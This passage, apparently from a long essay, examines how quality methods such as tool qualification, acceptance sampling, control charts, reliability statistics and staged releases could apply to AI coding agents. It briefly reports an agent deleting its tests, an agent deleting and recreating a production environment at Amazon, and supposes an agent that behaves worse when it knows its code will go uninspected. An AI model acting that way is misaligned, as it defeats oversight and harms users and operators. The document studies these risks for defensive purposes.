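| **Steam sterilisation** | The microbes on each item and how well steam reaches them | Sound installation, tests at the limits, repeated normal runs | Temperature, pressure and time | New equipment, site or product; worsening results |
| **Welding** | The materials and the welder's technique | Broken samples, and a test for each welder | Finished welds | A new metal or filler, an untested thickness, a long break from the work |
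| **Concrete** | The ingredients, mixing and weather | Trial mixes | Samples crushed during production | New ingredients or weak samples |
| **Aircraft software tools** | The errors a tool could add or miss | Tests against stated requirements, stricter where failures do more harm | Known faults in the tool | A new version, environment or use |

### Fowler's argument from tolerances

Fowler (2025), in *Some thoughts on LLMs and Software Development*, suggests that programmers may need to think more like other engineers. Structural engineers leave a margin for things they can't measure, and process engineers expect people to forget things sometimes. Programmers, unusually, have worked with deterministic machines, and Fowler recalls hearing early in his career that digital electronics had no concept of tolerances. He writes that language models may mark the point where software joins the rest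 of engineering "in a world on non-determinism".

He offers this as a possibility and doesn't work out what a tolerance for code would be. In the same post, he advises asking a model the same question more than once, or at least three times if the answer is a number, and comparing the answers. This helps show how much the answers vary. But engineers in the other fields also know enough about the variation to predict how often the product will fail, and they leave enough margin for the failures they expect.

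To make a similar case, a software team would first need a stable process. It could give its agent the same set of tasks every week and plot the results on a control chart. A large drop would show up, but small changes would be hard to see because an agent's score varies between identical runs. An agent with a steady success rate of 90% would be stable, but it would not be capable if the team could accept only one faulty change in a thousand.

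The process being studied also has to be finished. In its 1997 guide, the FDA warned against validating a process that is still under development. A team that rewrites its agent's instructions every few days will have trouble saying what its results apply to.

A known failure distribution is harder to obtain for coding agents. A syringe manufacturer can predict a failure rate of one in a million because microbes die at a measurable rate during sterilisation. Nobody has found a comparable law for coding agents. Doubling the sterilisation time has a predictable effect on the number of surviving microbes, but when Bjarnason and colleagues tested a coding agent, extra attempts did little for the tasks it kept failing.

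Tests on one task are also a weaker guide to other tasks than welding tests are to other thicknesses. A sample joint in 20-millimetre steel covers a range of thicknesses because the metal behaves much the same throughout that range. The 2024 models that Honarvar and colleagues tested could fail an exercise when only its numbers changed, so a team would have to establish which other tasks its agent handles reliably before claiming that its tests cover them.

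A coding agent's products also differ more from one another. A device factory makes one design many times, and a concrete supplier delivers the same mix to hundreds of sites, but a coding agent might write a discount function in the morning and a login page in the afternoon. Each is a new design, so a team may learn little about the second from the agent's success with the first. The comparison works best for repetitive jobs, such as the translation of Bun, where a team can judge later files partly by how the earlier ones turned out.

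Controlled change is the easiest of the other fields' conditions for a software team to meet. The team can run a model with public weights on its own servers and keep the same copy for years, though it would miss out on better models. A team that uses a commercial service depends on the provider to keep the model the same and to announce any changes.

### Small mistakes and large effects

The most serious objection to Fowler's suggestion is that the size of a mistake in code is unrelated to the size of its effect, so a safety margin can't be relied on to cover small mistakes. If a batch of concrete is 5% weaker than intended, the column can carry slightly less, and the safety factor easily covers the difference. In code, an extra zero that turns 0.9 into 0.09 would make the shop sell a $200 order for $18. In Bun, one leftover placeholder made the program fail on large projects.

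Every copy of a program also has the same mistakes. A truckload of weak concrete affects one part of one building, but a faulty discount function affects every customer who places the relevant kind of order. Calling code 95% correct makes little sense unless we know which 5% is wrong and who depends on it.

But engineers can build margins around code even if the code itself has none. Suppose the shop puts a small, carefully checked program between the discount function and the payment system. The program independently calculates the basket's undiscounted total and blocks any price below 90% or above 100% of it, allowing for rounding, so the $18 order can't go through. As long as every payment has to pass through this program, no customer pays more than the undiscounted total or gets more than 10% off, whatever the agent writes.

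The customer with the $100 basket would still pay $100 instead of $90, since both prices are within the permitted range. This is a tolerance in Fowler's sense, because the shop accepts that some prices will be wrong but limits how wrong they can be. But the limit applies to each order, so a mistake repeated over thousands of orders could still cost a lot of money.

*Isolation*, restricting what each part of a system can reach, can limit other kinds of damage. If the discount function can't read customers' card details, no mistake in it can leak them. This matters because a leaked card number, unlike a price, has no acceptable range. EASA advises developers of the most critical aircraft software to consider protection that works while the program runs, because relying only on probability or on analysing the code beforehand may not be appropriate.

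Redundancy is a less dependable source of margin because duplicates can fail together. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the computer that tracked its position had a backup running the same software. A number too large for the space allotted to it shut down the backup and then, less than a tenth of a second later, the main computer. The rocket broke up soon afterwards. Separately written programs do better than identical copies, but Ron and colleagues found that even programs written by different agents share some failures.

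Fowler's suggestion therefore works for systems that engineers can divide up and limit in this way, but they then have to verify the parts that enforce the limits. If the shop's price check is wrong, the margin disappears. This is often a good trade, because a program that compares two numbers is much easier to verify than an agent's whole shop. The suggestion helps less when the agent is writing something like a compiler, whose mistakes can end up in other programs without exceeding any obvious limit.

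### Qualifying a language model

Aviation applies the same rule to language models that write aircraft code as it does to older tools. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that AI tools may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their output. If people rely on the output for safety without verifying it, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. An agent may therefore write the code if it goes through the same checks as anyone else's.

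For critical software, those checks include comparing the source code with its requirements. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, notes that at the highest level, code without a corresponding requirement counts as a fault even if it works. At that level, an agent that added a useful but unrequested feature would be introducing a fault.

It is much less clear whether anyone could qualify a language model and skip those checks. ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), slides from a June workshop on using Linux in safety-critical systems, identifies two main obstacles. The output is probabilistic, which doesn't fit procedures built around predictable tools, and it may not be possible to estimate how often the tool raises false alarms or misses real problems. ELISA proposes keeping a person involved until the standards change.

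The second obstacle is more serious. Welding is not perfectly repeatable either, but fabricators can qualify a welding procedure because they know how the joints it produces behave. Engineers would need similar knowledge of a language model's mistakes. TQL-5 requires no evidence of how the tool was built, but the tool must still meet its stated requirements. The best AI reviewer in tests by Yang and colleagues missed more than a quarter of the bugs in public code. Engineers could set a requirement low enough for that reviewer to meet, but they could then drop very few other checks.

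Zietsman quotes aviation researchers who found that in machine learning, the link between requirements and implementation "is statistical rather than deterministic". That is a problem when the model itself is the product and runs on board an aircraft. It matters less when a model writes code on the ground, because the finished code stays the same and engineers can trace and test it as usual.

If someone did qualify a model, an update would put the qualification in doubt. Pothon explains that engineers can reuse a qualified tool unchanged only if the version, requirements and environment are the same. If the environment changes, they must show that the earlier evidence still applies. If the tool itself changes, they must analyse the effects and repeat the verification those effects require. EASA also includes new tool versions among the changes engineers should assess.

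The developer of an ordinary tool can often show that an update affects only one function, and then retest only that function. The maker of a language model can't easily do this, because training can alter how the model responds to almost any request. In Jacopin's experiment, for example, Claude Haiku 3 kept its tests but its successor deleted them, so evidence about the first model's behavior would not have held for the second. Most new versions would probably need something close to a full requalification.

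Researchers in other fields have reached similar conclusions. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), on industrial plants, calls the model "a moving target" because providers may change it without notice. It recommends fixing the version, recording it with each decision and replaying a set of past faults after every update. A separate validator decides whether the new model passes, since its correct answers may be worded differently from the old model's. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), on robots, warns against installing an update merely because it raises the average benchmark score, since the model can still get worse at the one task a factory depends on.

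Requalifying each new model would be burdensome given how quickly models now change. Only five months separated the two Claude models that Yang and colleagues compared. If requalification took six months, engineers would always be using a model that its maker had already replaced. They would also miss improvements, since the newer of those two models found far more bugs.

Zietsman describes the FDA's partial solution for AI inside medical devices, the *predetermined change control plan*, in which a manufacturer defines in advance how its algorithm may change and what performance it must maintain. A software team could do the same for its agent by agreeing on the tasks that each new model must complete before it replaces the old one. The team would need to update those tasks periodically, because a later model might have been trained on them.

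Zietsman proposes that an agent's written instructions state how people will verify its work and which changes make the instructions out of date. He recommends a framework for this that he developed himself. Naming the approved model in the instructions would take a team almost no effort and would help it notice when someone had switched to another. But even well-written instructions are not evidence that the agent follows them.

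Standards bodies and regulators are writing rules specifically for AI. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026) lists a draft standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, and an aviation standard, ED-324, planned for the end of 2026. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA's first proposed rules on trustworthy AI cover systems that learn from data but leave generative AI, which includes language models, for later. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed further guidance that adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and highly automated operations.

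Safety evidence prepared by AI would still need human review. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) suggests that language models could help prepare the documents for certifying car chips, such as tables of possible faults and their effects. But it warns that the models can invent plausible entries, so experts would have to check their output as strictly as the chip's safety level demands.

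## Periodic human checks and the limits of statistical evidence

Nobody has found a law that predicts how often a coding agent fails, but a team can estimate the rate by having people read some of the agent's changes, which takes much less work than reading them all. If the team picks the changes at random, it can also calculate how far off the estimate might be.

### From a sample to a claim about every change

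Suppose the online shop has merged 3,000 agent-written changes that nobody read. An engineer picks 299 of them at random, checks each one carefully and finds no defects. If 1% of the changes were defective, each pick would have a 99% chance of being sound, and the chance that all 299 were sound would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. At higher defect rates, the chance would be even lower. The shop can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the changes are defective, meaning that if the true rate were 1% or more, a sample of 299 would have no defects less than one time in 20.

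For any defect rate *p*, the number *n* of clean inspections has to satisfy

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

For small error rates, the number of clean inspections needed, *n*, is roughly 3 divided by the claimed maximum rate, *p*. Thirty clean inspections therefore support a claim that the error rate is at most about 10%, and a claim of 0.1% requires 3,000.

The number of inspections needed hardly depends on how much code the agent wrote. If the shop merged 30,000 changes instead of 3,000, about 299 inspections would still be enough, although 1% would then mean 300 defective changes instead of 30. The team must also choose its plan in advance, because an engineer who extends the sample whenever the result is bad gives a poor process extra chances to pass. A plan that tolerates one defect needs 473 inspections for the same claim.

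All this assumes that the engineer misses nothing. If the engineer catches 60% of defects, 299 clean inspections show only that fewer than 1% of changes have a defect this engineer would find. The bound on all defects is 1% divided by 0.6, or about 1.7%, and lowering it to 1% would take 498 inspections. Inspecting more changes won't expose a misunderstanding that the engineer shares with the agent.

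A team also can't assume that old approvals involved careful inspection. *Who Approved This?* (2026) reports that reviewers at a financial technology startup asked for corrections on 18 of 344 changes after the company began gating merges, compared with 12 of 442 before. These figures don't show how closely reviewers read the other changes. One of the two engineers who described their work found a test that failed on three of five runs on their own machine, although the automatic checks had passed. The other said that review mattered when they tested the change against something outside it, such as boundary values, and added little when they only read the code. An engineer who checks the shop's sample should therefore run the discount function on a $100 order.

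### Dodge's plan for continuous production

A sample from a finished batch describes only that batch, but an agent keeps producing changes. Harold Dodge, who worked at Bell Laboratories until 1958 according to ASQ, the American Society for Quality, published a plan for continuous production in 1943. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, sets out its rules:

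1. Inspect every item until *i* items in a row have no defect.
2. Then inspect only a fraction *f* of the items, chosen at random.
3. As soon as an inspected item has a defect, return to inspecting everything.

Suppose the shop sets *i* to 50 and *f* to 10%, 2% of the agent's changes are defective, and the reviewer finds and repairs every defect in the changes they inspect. The chance that 50 changes in a row are sound is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, so the reviewer often has to start counting again. On average, the reviewer inspects 87 changes before completing this stage.

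The reviewer then inspects one change in ten. Each new change has a 0.2% chance of being both inspected and defective, so this stage lasts 500 changes on average, of which the reviewer inspects 50. A full cycle has about 587 changes, and the reviewer inspects 137 of them, or 23%. The 450 uninspected changes contain about nine defective ones, so about 1.5% of the output is still defective.

In general, the share inspected is

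*F* = *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)^*i*)

and the share of output that remains defective is *p*(1 − *F*). With the shop's settings, this gives the following results.

| Changes defective when written | Share inspected | Output still defective |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 12.5% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 15.5% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 23.4% | 1.5% |
| 4% | 46.1% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 95.6% | 0.4% |

The defect rate of the output peaks at about 2.2%, when roughly 4% of the agent's changes are defective before review. If the agent gets worse than that, the reviewer spends most of the time on full inspection and catches most of the defects. This protects users, but a team whose agent gets 10% of its changes wrong would again have to read nearly every change.

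A reviewer who misses defects also triggers full inspection less often. A reviewer who catches 60% of defects finds them in only 1.2% of the changes they inspect. As a result, they read only 17% of all changes, and 1.8% of the output remains defective.

Under this plan, the team also takes time to notice that an agent has got worse. If a model update raises the defect rate to 10% while the reviewer is reading one change in ten, each new change has a 1% chance of triggering full inspection, which therefore takes 100 changes on average. To be 95% sure of noticing, the team has to wait for 299 changes, by the same arithmetic as before. Dodge used this kind of calculation to choose *f*.

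*A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) explains that the inspector has to classify every unit as defective or not. Code reviewers comment on anything from an unclear name to a security hole, so before applying the plan to code, the shop would have to decide which problems count as defects. Switching to full inspection after a single defect can also disrupt a team's work. In Dodge and Torrey's later version of the plan, inspectors return to full inspection only if they find a second defect soon after the first.

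### A limit that depends on stability

Dodge's limit of 2.2% holds only if the process is in *statistical control*. Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, define this to mean that every item has the same probability of being defective, independently of the others. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without this assumption, though a different one. By the formula Hryniewicz gives, the shop's limit would be 15%.

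Suppose an agent writes only sound code during full inspection and only defective code during sampling. The reviewer passes 50 sound changes and then starts sampling. On average, the first change the reviewer inspects after that is the tenth. The reviewer repairs it, but nine defective changes have already gone through, which is 15% of the 60 changes.

A statistician later compared this case to an evil demon trying to outsmart the inspector, and critics consider it hardly realistic for a factory. Milder versions are quite plausible for code. A team may try a new agent on simple tasks, see 50 clean changes, and then give it harder work just as the team relaxes inspection. An agent that could tell when people would read its code would be closer to the demon. The shop should therefore choose which changes to inspect only after the agent has finished them.

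### Control charts and Deming's objection to inspection

Dodge's plan mainly removes defects. Walter Shewhart, who also worked at Bell, introduced control charts to show when a process has changed. Suppose the shop's engineers check 100 random changes every week and, over several months, find defects in an average of five. If the process stays the same, the weekly number will still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

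√(100 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 2.2

Shewhart's usual upper limit is three standard deviations above the average, or about 11.5 defective changes a week here. A week with eight is therefore within the expected variation, while a week with 12 is a reason to look for a cause, such as a model update. If the team rewrote the agent's instructions after every slightly bad week, it would mostly be reacting to chance.

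The limit keeps false alarms to about one in 230 weeks, but it also makes the chart slow to detect a rise in the defect rate. If the rate doubles to 10%, the chance of seeing 12 or more defective changes in a given week is only about 30%, so the team would typically take three or four weeks to notice.

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught Shewhart's methods to Japanese manufacturers after the Second World War, argued that companies should stop depending on inspection for quality. By the time an inspector sees a product, any defect is already in it. Sorting good products from bad costs money and leaves the cause of the defects in place. Deming also warned that two inspectors can be less reliable than one because each relies on the other. The same could happen when a person and an AI tool both review a change. He accepted full inspection where mistakes are unavoidable and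 intolerable, as in some bank calculations, and the shop's card payments seem similar.

His cost rule makes the argument more precise. Suppose it costs $40 to inspect a change, an escaped defect costs $2,000 on average, and the defect rate is steady. If more than 2% of changes are defective, inspecting each one saves more than it costs on average, so the shop should inspect them all. Below 2%, it should inspect none. If the reviewer catches only 60% of defects, the threshold rises to 3.3%. Sampling is never the cheapest choice here, because the expected saving from inspection is the same for every change.

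The rule assumes that the shop knows its defect rate and that the rate is steady, and the shop can learn this only by checking some changes. Sampling is therefore useful mostly for what it reveals about the process, which is the use of inspection that Deming favoured. Reading 299 of 3,000 changes removes at most about a tenth of the defects. But if reviewers find three changes that round half a cent incorrectly, the shop can add a rounding rule to the specification and a test for it, and prevent the same mistake in thousands of later changes.

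### How code breaks the assumptions

A random sample gives a valid bound for the batch it came from, even if the changes in that batch vary widely. The bound may not hold for next month's changes. Suppose an agent gets 0.5% of easy changes wrong and 5% of hard ones. If 90% of its work is easy, its defect rate is just under 1%. If the team then gives the same agent equal amounts of easy and hard work, the rate rises to 2.75%.

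A model update can change the defect rate even when the work stays the same. The safest response is to treat the new model as a new process and return to full inspection. But the 50 clean changes in a row that Dodge's plan requires in the example support only a claim that fewer than 6% of changes are defective. Requiring 299 in a row would be stricter, but every defect restarts the count, so an agent with a 1% defect rate would need about 1,900 changes on average to reach 299.

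Sampling therefore suits large teams better than small ones. A team that merges 3,000 changes a month can inspect 299 of them within days of a model update. A team that merges 100 a month and gets a new model every five months would have to inspect 299 of every 500 changes to support a claim that each model's defect rate is below 1%, which would save less than half the work of reading them all.

A random sample can also miss rare but serious defects. Suppose three of the 3,000 changes would expose customers' card details. A random sample of 299 changes misses all three about 73% of the time. If the engineer detects 60% of the defects in the changes reviewed, the chance of finding none of the three rises to about 83%. The shop could therefore truthfully report a low defect rate while its software still exposes customers' card details.

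### Sampling by risk

The shop can reduce this danger by inspecting more of the changes that could do serious harm. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 changes affect payments or permissions. The shop inspects 150 of those and 150 of the other 2,700, and finds six defective changes in the first group and three in the second. Each inspected change in the first group represents two changes, and each in the second represents 18, so the estimate is 6 × 2 + 3 × 18 = 66 defective changes, or 2.2% of the total. Simply dividing the nine defects by the 300 inspected changes would give 3%, which is too high because risky changes make up half the sample but only a tenth of all changes.

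The shop should inspect all 300 risky changes if it can. It should still sample the rest, partly because it may have misjudged which changes are risky. For example, a change to the product descriptions could expose customer data.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, Meta's system for deciding which changes can be merged without human review. RADAR includes a model that scores each change by how likely it is to cause a serious problem, mainly a production incident. As an example of the score's goal, the paper describes flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. A random 10% would include only about 10% of them. The model in this example would still miss 40% of the changes that cause incidents.

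RADAR sets different conditions for changes from different sources. Many of Meta's agent-written changes come from *runbooks*, which are stored instructions for a particular kind of task, such as removing unused code. A runbook's changes can skip human review only if its past changes have caused no incidents in the last 60 days, have rarely been reversed or rejected, and are numerous enough to judge. Each new change must then get a low enough risk score and pass an AI review that looks for signs of danger. Approved changes merge after a set waiting period, and a person can still reject them during that time. Meta also limits how many changes a runbook can merge in a day, up to 2,000 for those with the best records.

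Under the zero-defect rule, a runbook that has merged 300 changes without an incident supports a claim that fewer than 1% of its changes cause one. At 2,000 changes a day for 60 days without an incident, the bound would be about one in 40,000. But such a record counts only incidents that someone noticed and traced to a change, and it covers the runbook's work only with the model that was writing the code at the time.

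At Meta, RADAR has merged more than 331,000 changes. The changes it reviewed were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Adams and colleagues caution that this comparison isn't a causal estimate. RADAR picks changes because they look safe, so they should cause fewer incidents whoever approves them. The figures show that Meta can identify a large group of low-risk changes. To find out how many ordinary defects those changes contain, Meta would need people to carefully check a random sample.

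Published examples of companies that regularly have people review a sample of agent-written code are hard to find. Meta merges some of its human engineers' changes before reviewing them, but it delays their review instead of sampling them. At the company that He and colleagues studied, some changes began to go through AI review and automatic approval late in the study, and a sample of those changes would be the most informative.

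*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes a related check for companies that build advanced AI. Independent auditors would pick an important piece of research or engineering and, much like thesis examiners, ask the people responsible for it to explain its design and behaviour without AI help. If they couldn't, they would have to stop work on it, and on any release that depended on it, until they had fixed the problem. According to the proposal, no published scheme for advanced AI makes such understanding a condition of further development.

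Comprehension audits would test understanding rather than measure defect rates. Auditors would also choose important work rather than a random sample, so a team couldn't generalize the results to the rest of its code. But the proposal cites a 1996 experiment in which people checked automated advice more carefully when they felt accountable for their decisions. If that applies here, auditing a few changes could make engineers more careful with all of them, an effect that sampling calculations don't include.

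### Operating history as evidence

The same arithmetic applies to runs of a finished program. A fixed program is either right or wrong on any given input, but it still has a failure probability because its inputs arrive unpredictably, as Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). The discount function always fails on a $100 order, so if one order in 500 is for exactly $100, it fails on one order in 500.

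According to *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015), engineers need 3 × 10^*x* hours of operation without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that a program fails less than once in 10^*x* hours.

| Claimed limit on failures | Failure-free hours needed | One copy running nonstop | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
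| One in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

The last row is roughly what people demand of software whose failure could crash an aircraft. Butler and Finelli used an even stricter example, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. They calculated that testing one system would take over a million years on average to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 at once would take 114 years. They concluded that testing can't establish failure rates this low.

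Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 from a different starting point. Suppose engineers begin with no idea of the failure rate and treat every value as equally plausible. After *t* hours without a failure, the chance that the program will run for another *s* hours without one is

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has a 91% chance of surviving the next 100 hours, but only a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 and a 9% chance of surviving another 10,000.

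Even these figures depend on conditions that are hard to meet. Ladkin and Littlewood require that future inputs follow exactly the same distribution as past ones, that someone notices every failure, and that the chance of failure stays constant. The program must also behave as if each run were its first.

A program with an excellent record can still fail for a customer whose inputs have a similar distribution to those in the record. For example, some programs have a maintenance mode that a special combination of inputs switches on, and in that mode they stop doing their normal job. The records a customer sees will usually leave out such sessions because they aren't part of ordinary use. If the customer's own system occasionally sends that combination, the program will fail there.

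Some dependencies are also hidden from the people who wrote the software. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a program didn't depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

Some engineers reject this kind of calculation for software. In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, Ladkin (2022) replies to two critics who call the model "flawed" and argues that their examples don't meet its conditions. This defends the mathematics, but a team still has to show that its own program meets those conditions. The shop would have trouble showing this, because its customers behave differently during a sale and it may never hear from a customer who paid $10 too much.

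### Ways around the limit

Testing can run faster than real use. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) notes that 4.61 million tests without a failure give 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million runs. His team's test system ran 320 tests a second on one processor core, so that many tests would take about four hours. He adds that the tests must resemble real use and that a test oracle must judge whether every result is correct.

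For small programs, a team can do better by testing every possible input. At the same speed, the shop could test its discount function on all 100,001 totals from $0 to $1,000 in about five minutes. As long as the oracle expected $90 for a $100 order, the test would certainly find the mistake, which random tests usually miss.

Faster testing helps much less with software that runs continuously. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system acts only once a month and engineers can test each action in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough even for their extreme target. But a flight control system handles ten or more inputs every second, and testing it in real time would again take over a million years.

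They also rejected two other shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one program they considered, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach their target after 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to run separately written versions together and multiply their failure rates. If each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail together about once in ten billion hours. But the true rate could be once in ten million hours, and engineers could test for 100 years without seeing a joint failure. They might then wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

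Ashmore argues that modest reliability figures are still useful. Suppose a program and a mechanical device back each other up, and the device fails one time in 100. If engineers assume that the program practically never fails, they will look for weaknesses elsewhere. If they can justify only a figure of one failure in 100 for the program too, both will fail together one time in 10,000 if their failures are independent, and this pair may be the weakest part of the system.

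### Prior evidence and parallel copies

Engineers usually have some evidence about the failure rate before they start testing. They may have a proof or a very simple design, or know how similar programs turned out. Suppose this evidence makes the shop 90% sure that a program has no faults, and suppose a faulty program would fail on average once in 1,000 runs. A faulty program would then have less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000 runs. After 5,000 runs without a failure, the shop can be 99.9% sure that the program has no faults.

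But if a faulty program would fail only once in a million runs, it would almost certainly pass the 5,000 runs too, and the shop's confidence would barely rise above 90%. Testing quickly rules out frequent failures, but confidence about very rare ones has to come almost entirely from the prior evidence. For the most demanding claims, a proof that covers every input is therefore far more useful than a longer test. But the shop has to be able to justify its initial 90% with more than an impression that the model is very good.

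Running many copies of a program at once adds operating hours quickly. If 100 million people each use a phone app for an hour a day, the app accumulates three billion hours in a month. These hours can be combined as evidence only if the copies run the same version and people use them in enough different ways. A thousand servers that process the same order add no more evidence than one. Failures can still go unnoticed, and if the evidence comes from real use, customers suffer the failures that occur.

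### When every release is a new program

An operating record describes only the version of the software that produced it. Littlewood and Wright studied how many failure-free tests safety-critical software needs after engineers have found a failure and fixed the fault. The fix may have introduced another fault, and the earlier tests were run on a slightly different program. After a small repair, most of the program is unchanged, so its history still provides some evidence. If an agent rewrites the whole program, the new version may have entirely different faults. Bun's Rust version had 19 regressions, even though people had used the Zig version for years.

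Frequent rewriting therefore limits how reliable a team can show its software to be. If the shop replaces its program every week, the count of failure-free hours restarts with each release, and no version runs for more than 168 hours on each server. With one server and no failures, the shop can claim only that the program fails less than once in about 56 hours. With 1,000 servers and no failures, it can claim less than once in about 56,000 hours, if the servers handle different orders.

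The shop can still learn something from its earlier releases about how well its agent writes new ones, but it has to count releases instead of hours. Five releases in a row without a failure support only the claim that fewer than 45% of releases fail. Supporting a claim of fewer than 1% would again take 299 in a row. At one release a week, that is almost six years, during which the agent's model would probably change many times.

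A team can preserve part of the record by leaving some code unchanged. The shop's small program that blocks prices outside the permitted range could stay the same while agents rewrite everything around it. Its record would then keep growing, although a new discount function might send it prices it had never processed.

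## Release in stages, failures and responsibility

A new release has no operating record of its own, however long the previous version ran, but a team can limit how many users it reaches before problems show up. In a *canary release*, the team gives the new version to a small share of users and leaves the rest on the old one. Google's *Canarying Releases* calls the first group the canary and the second the control. Software compares the two, and if the canary does much worse, the team *rolls back*, returning those users to the old version. Otherwise, the team moves more users to the new version in steps.

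Google's engineers release code in stages even when it has passed its tests, because a test system never exactly matches the real one. In their experience, new versions and changed settings trigger most incidents.

### How many customers meet a fault

Suppose the shop has grown, and 1,000 customers now check out every minute. The number who meet a fault before the shop rolls back is

customers per minute × share on the new version × share of those who meet the fault × minutes until rollback

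The new version might break the checkout for one customer in five, and the shop might take five minutes to notice and ten more to roll back. In that case, a full release would stop 3,000 customers from paying, compared with 30 for a release to 1% of customers.

Google's example uses the same arithmetic and assumes that a team detects the fault equally fast in a full release and a small one. That is reasonable for an obvious fault, but a rare one takes much longer to detect in a small group. Suppose the new version's checkout crashes only on orders of exactly $100, which are one order in 500, and the old version already fails for one customer in 1,000. After 10,000 checkouts, the shop would expect about ten failures with the old version and 30 with the new one, which is a clear difference. A full release reaches 10,000 checkouts in ten minutes, while a 1% release takes almost 17 hours. By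 then, about 20 customers have hit the new fault in either case. The small release spares only the 20 or so others who would have hit it during the ten-minute rollback.

| Fault in the new version | Customers affected, full release | Customers affected, 1% release |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout fails for one in five | 3,000 | 30 |
| Checkout fails for one in 500 | About 40, in 20 minutes | About 20, in 17 hours |
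| One in 500 pays $10 too much | Two a minute until someone notices | One every 50 minutes until someone notices |

The shop had the fault in the last row. Nothing crashes, so the error rate doesn't change. Comparing prices with the old version wouldn't help either. The old version had no discount and the new one fails to apply it to a $100 order, so both charge $100. The comparison would flag every order that got the discount, but none that should have got it and didn't.

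Google's engineers recommend judging a canary by no more than about a dozen measurements that reflect what users experience, such as failed requests and slow responses. Adding measurements that fluctuate for no good reason, such as how busy the processor is, will give the shop false alarms, and people may start ignoring the comparison. The engineers also warn against replacing the old version completely and comparing results before and after, because something else may have changed in the meantime.

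Coding agents make this harder by increasing the number of releases. Google advises running one canary at a time, so a team that releases 20 times a day has at most 72 minutes for each. At 1% exposure, the shop would see only 720 checkouts in that time, far too few to reveal the rare crash. To reach 10,000 checkouts, it would have to expose about 14% of its customers, and the obvious fault would then stop about 420 customers from paying. The shop could instead put more changes into each release, but that would make it harder to tell which change was at fault.

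A staged release also fails if nobody measures the right thing. CloudKitchens, a company that runs kitchens for delivery restaurants, used to release to three regions in turn, an hour apart, so that engineers could stop a bad version after the first. The company's *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* reports that many bad versions still reached the third region undetected, even though the first handled 33% of the traffic.

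### What a rollback can't undo

Google Cloud describes a policy in which teams roll back first when something breaks and investigate afterwards, because hurried repairs often fail or make things worse. A team may want to write a quick repair instead, especially if an agent can produce one in minutes.

But rolling back restores only the program. If the new version has deleted orders, the shop needs a backup of them. Seemann distinguishes errors that a company can put right, such as a wrongly applied shopping discount for which the seller can offer compensation, from more serious ones. His examples of serious errors include the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter, a spacecraft worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and Therac-25, a radiation machine whose software gave patients fatal overdoses. Refunding the fare also doesn't fully compensate a traveller who misses a flight because of a software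 error.

A data leak is one of the serious errors, and releasing the new version to only 1% of customers may not limit it much, because those customers typically share a database with everyone else. If the new version lets any customer open any other customer's records, a single attacker in that 1% could copy them all. Rolling back after the shop notices the leak can't undo the copying, so the shop has to prevent it by isolating new code from sensitive data.

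*Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Hoda and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending code review into the period after release. Released code would remain provisional while AI agents monitored its execution, its resource use and any departures from expected behaviour. This is a vision paper and reports no trial of the idea. Monitoring would help with faults that develop slowly or appear only under heavy use, and it would give teams evidence about code that nobody had read. But a monitor, like a test, needs a test oracle. If the oracle doesn't include the $90 price, the monitor won't flag an error when customers are charged $100.

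### Two failures at Amazon

In December 2025, an outage at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, affected Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending. Amazon confirms this, says the outage affected one geographic region, and attributes it to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions).

The Financial Times gave a fuller account, citing people familiar with the matter. According to Reuters' summary, engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make certain changes, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. Amazon denies that AI was to blame and called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. According to The Decoder, the company told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

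These accounts conflict less than the dispute suggests. An agent can delete a running system only if somebody has given it permission, and an engineer with the same permissions could have made the same mistake. The permissions were therefore a cause, even if an agent made the decision. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes AWS as saying that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access, which means a second person checks access to live systems but does not necessarily read the code.

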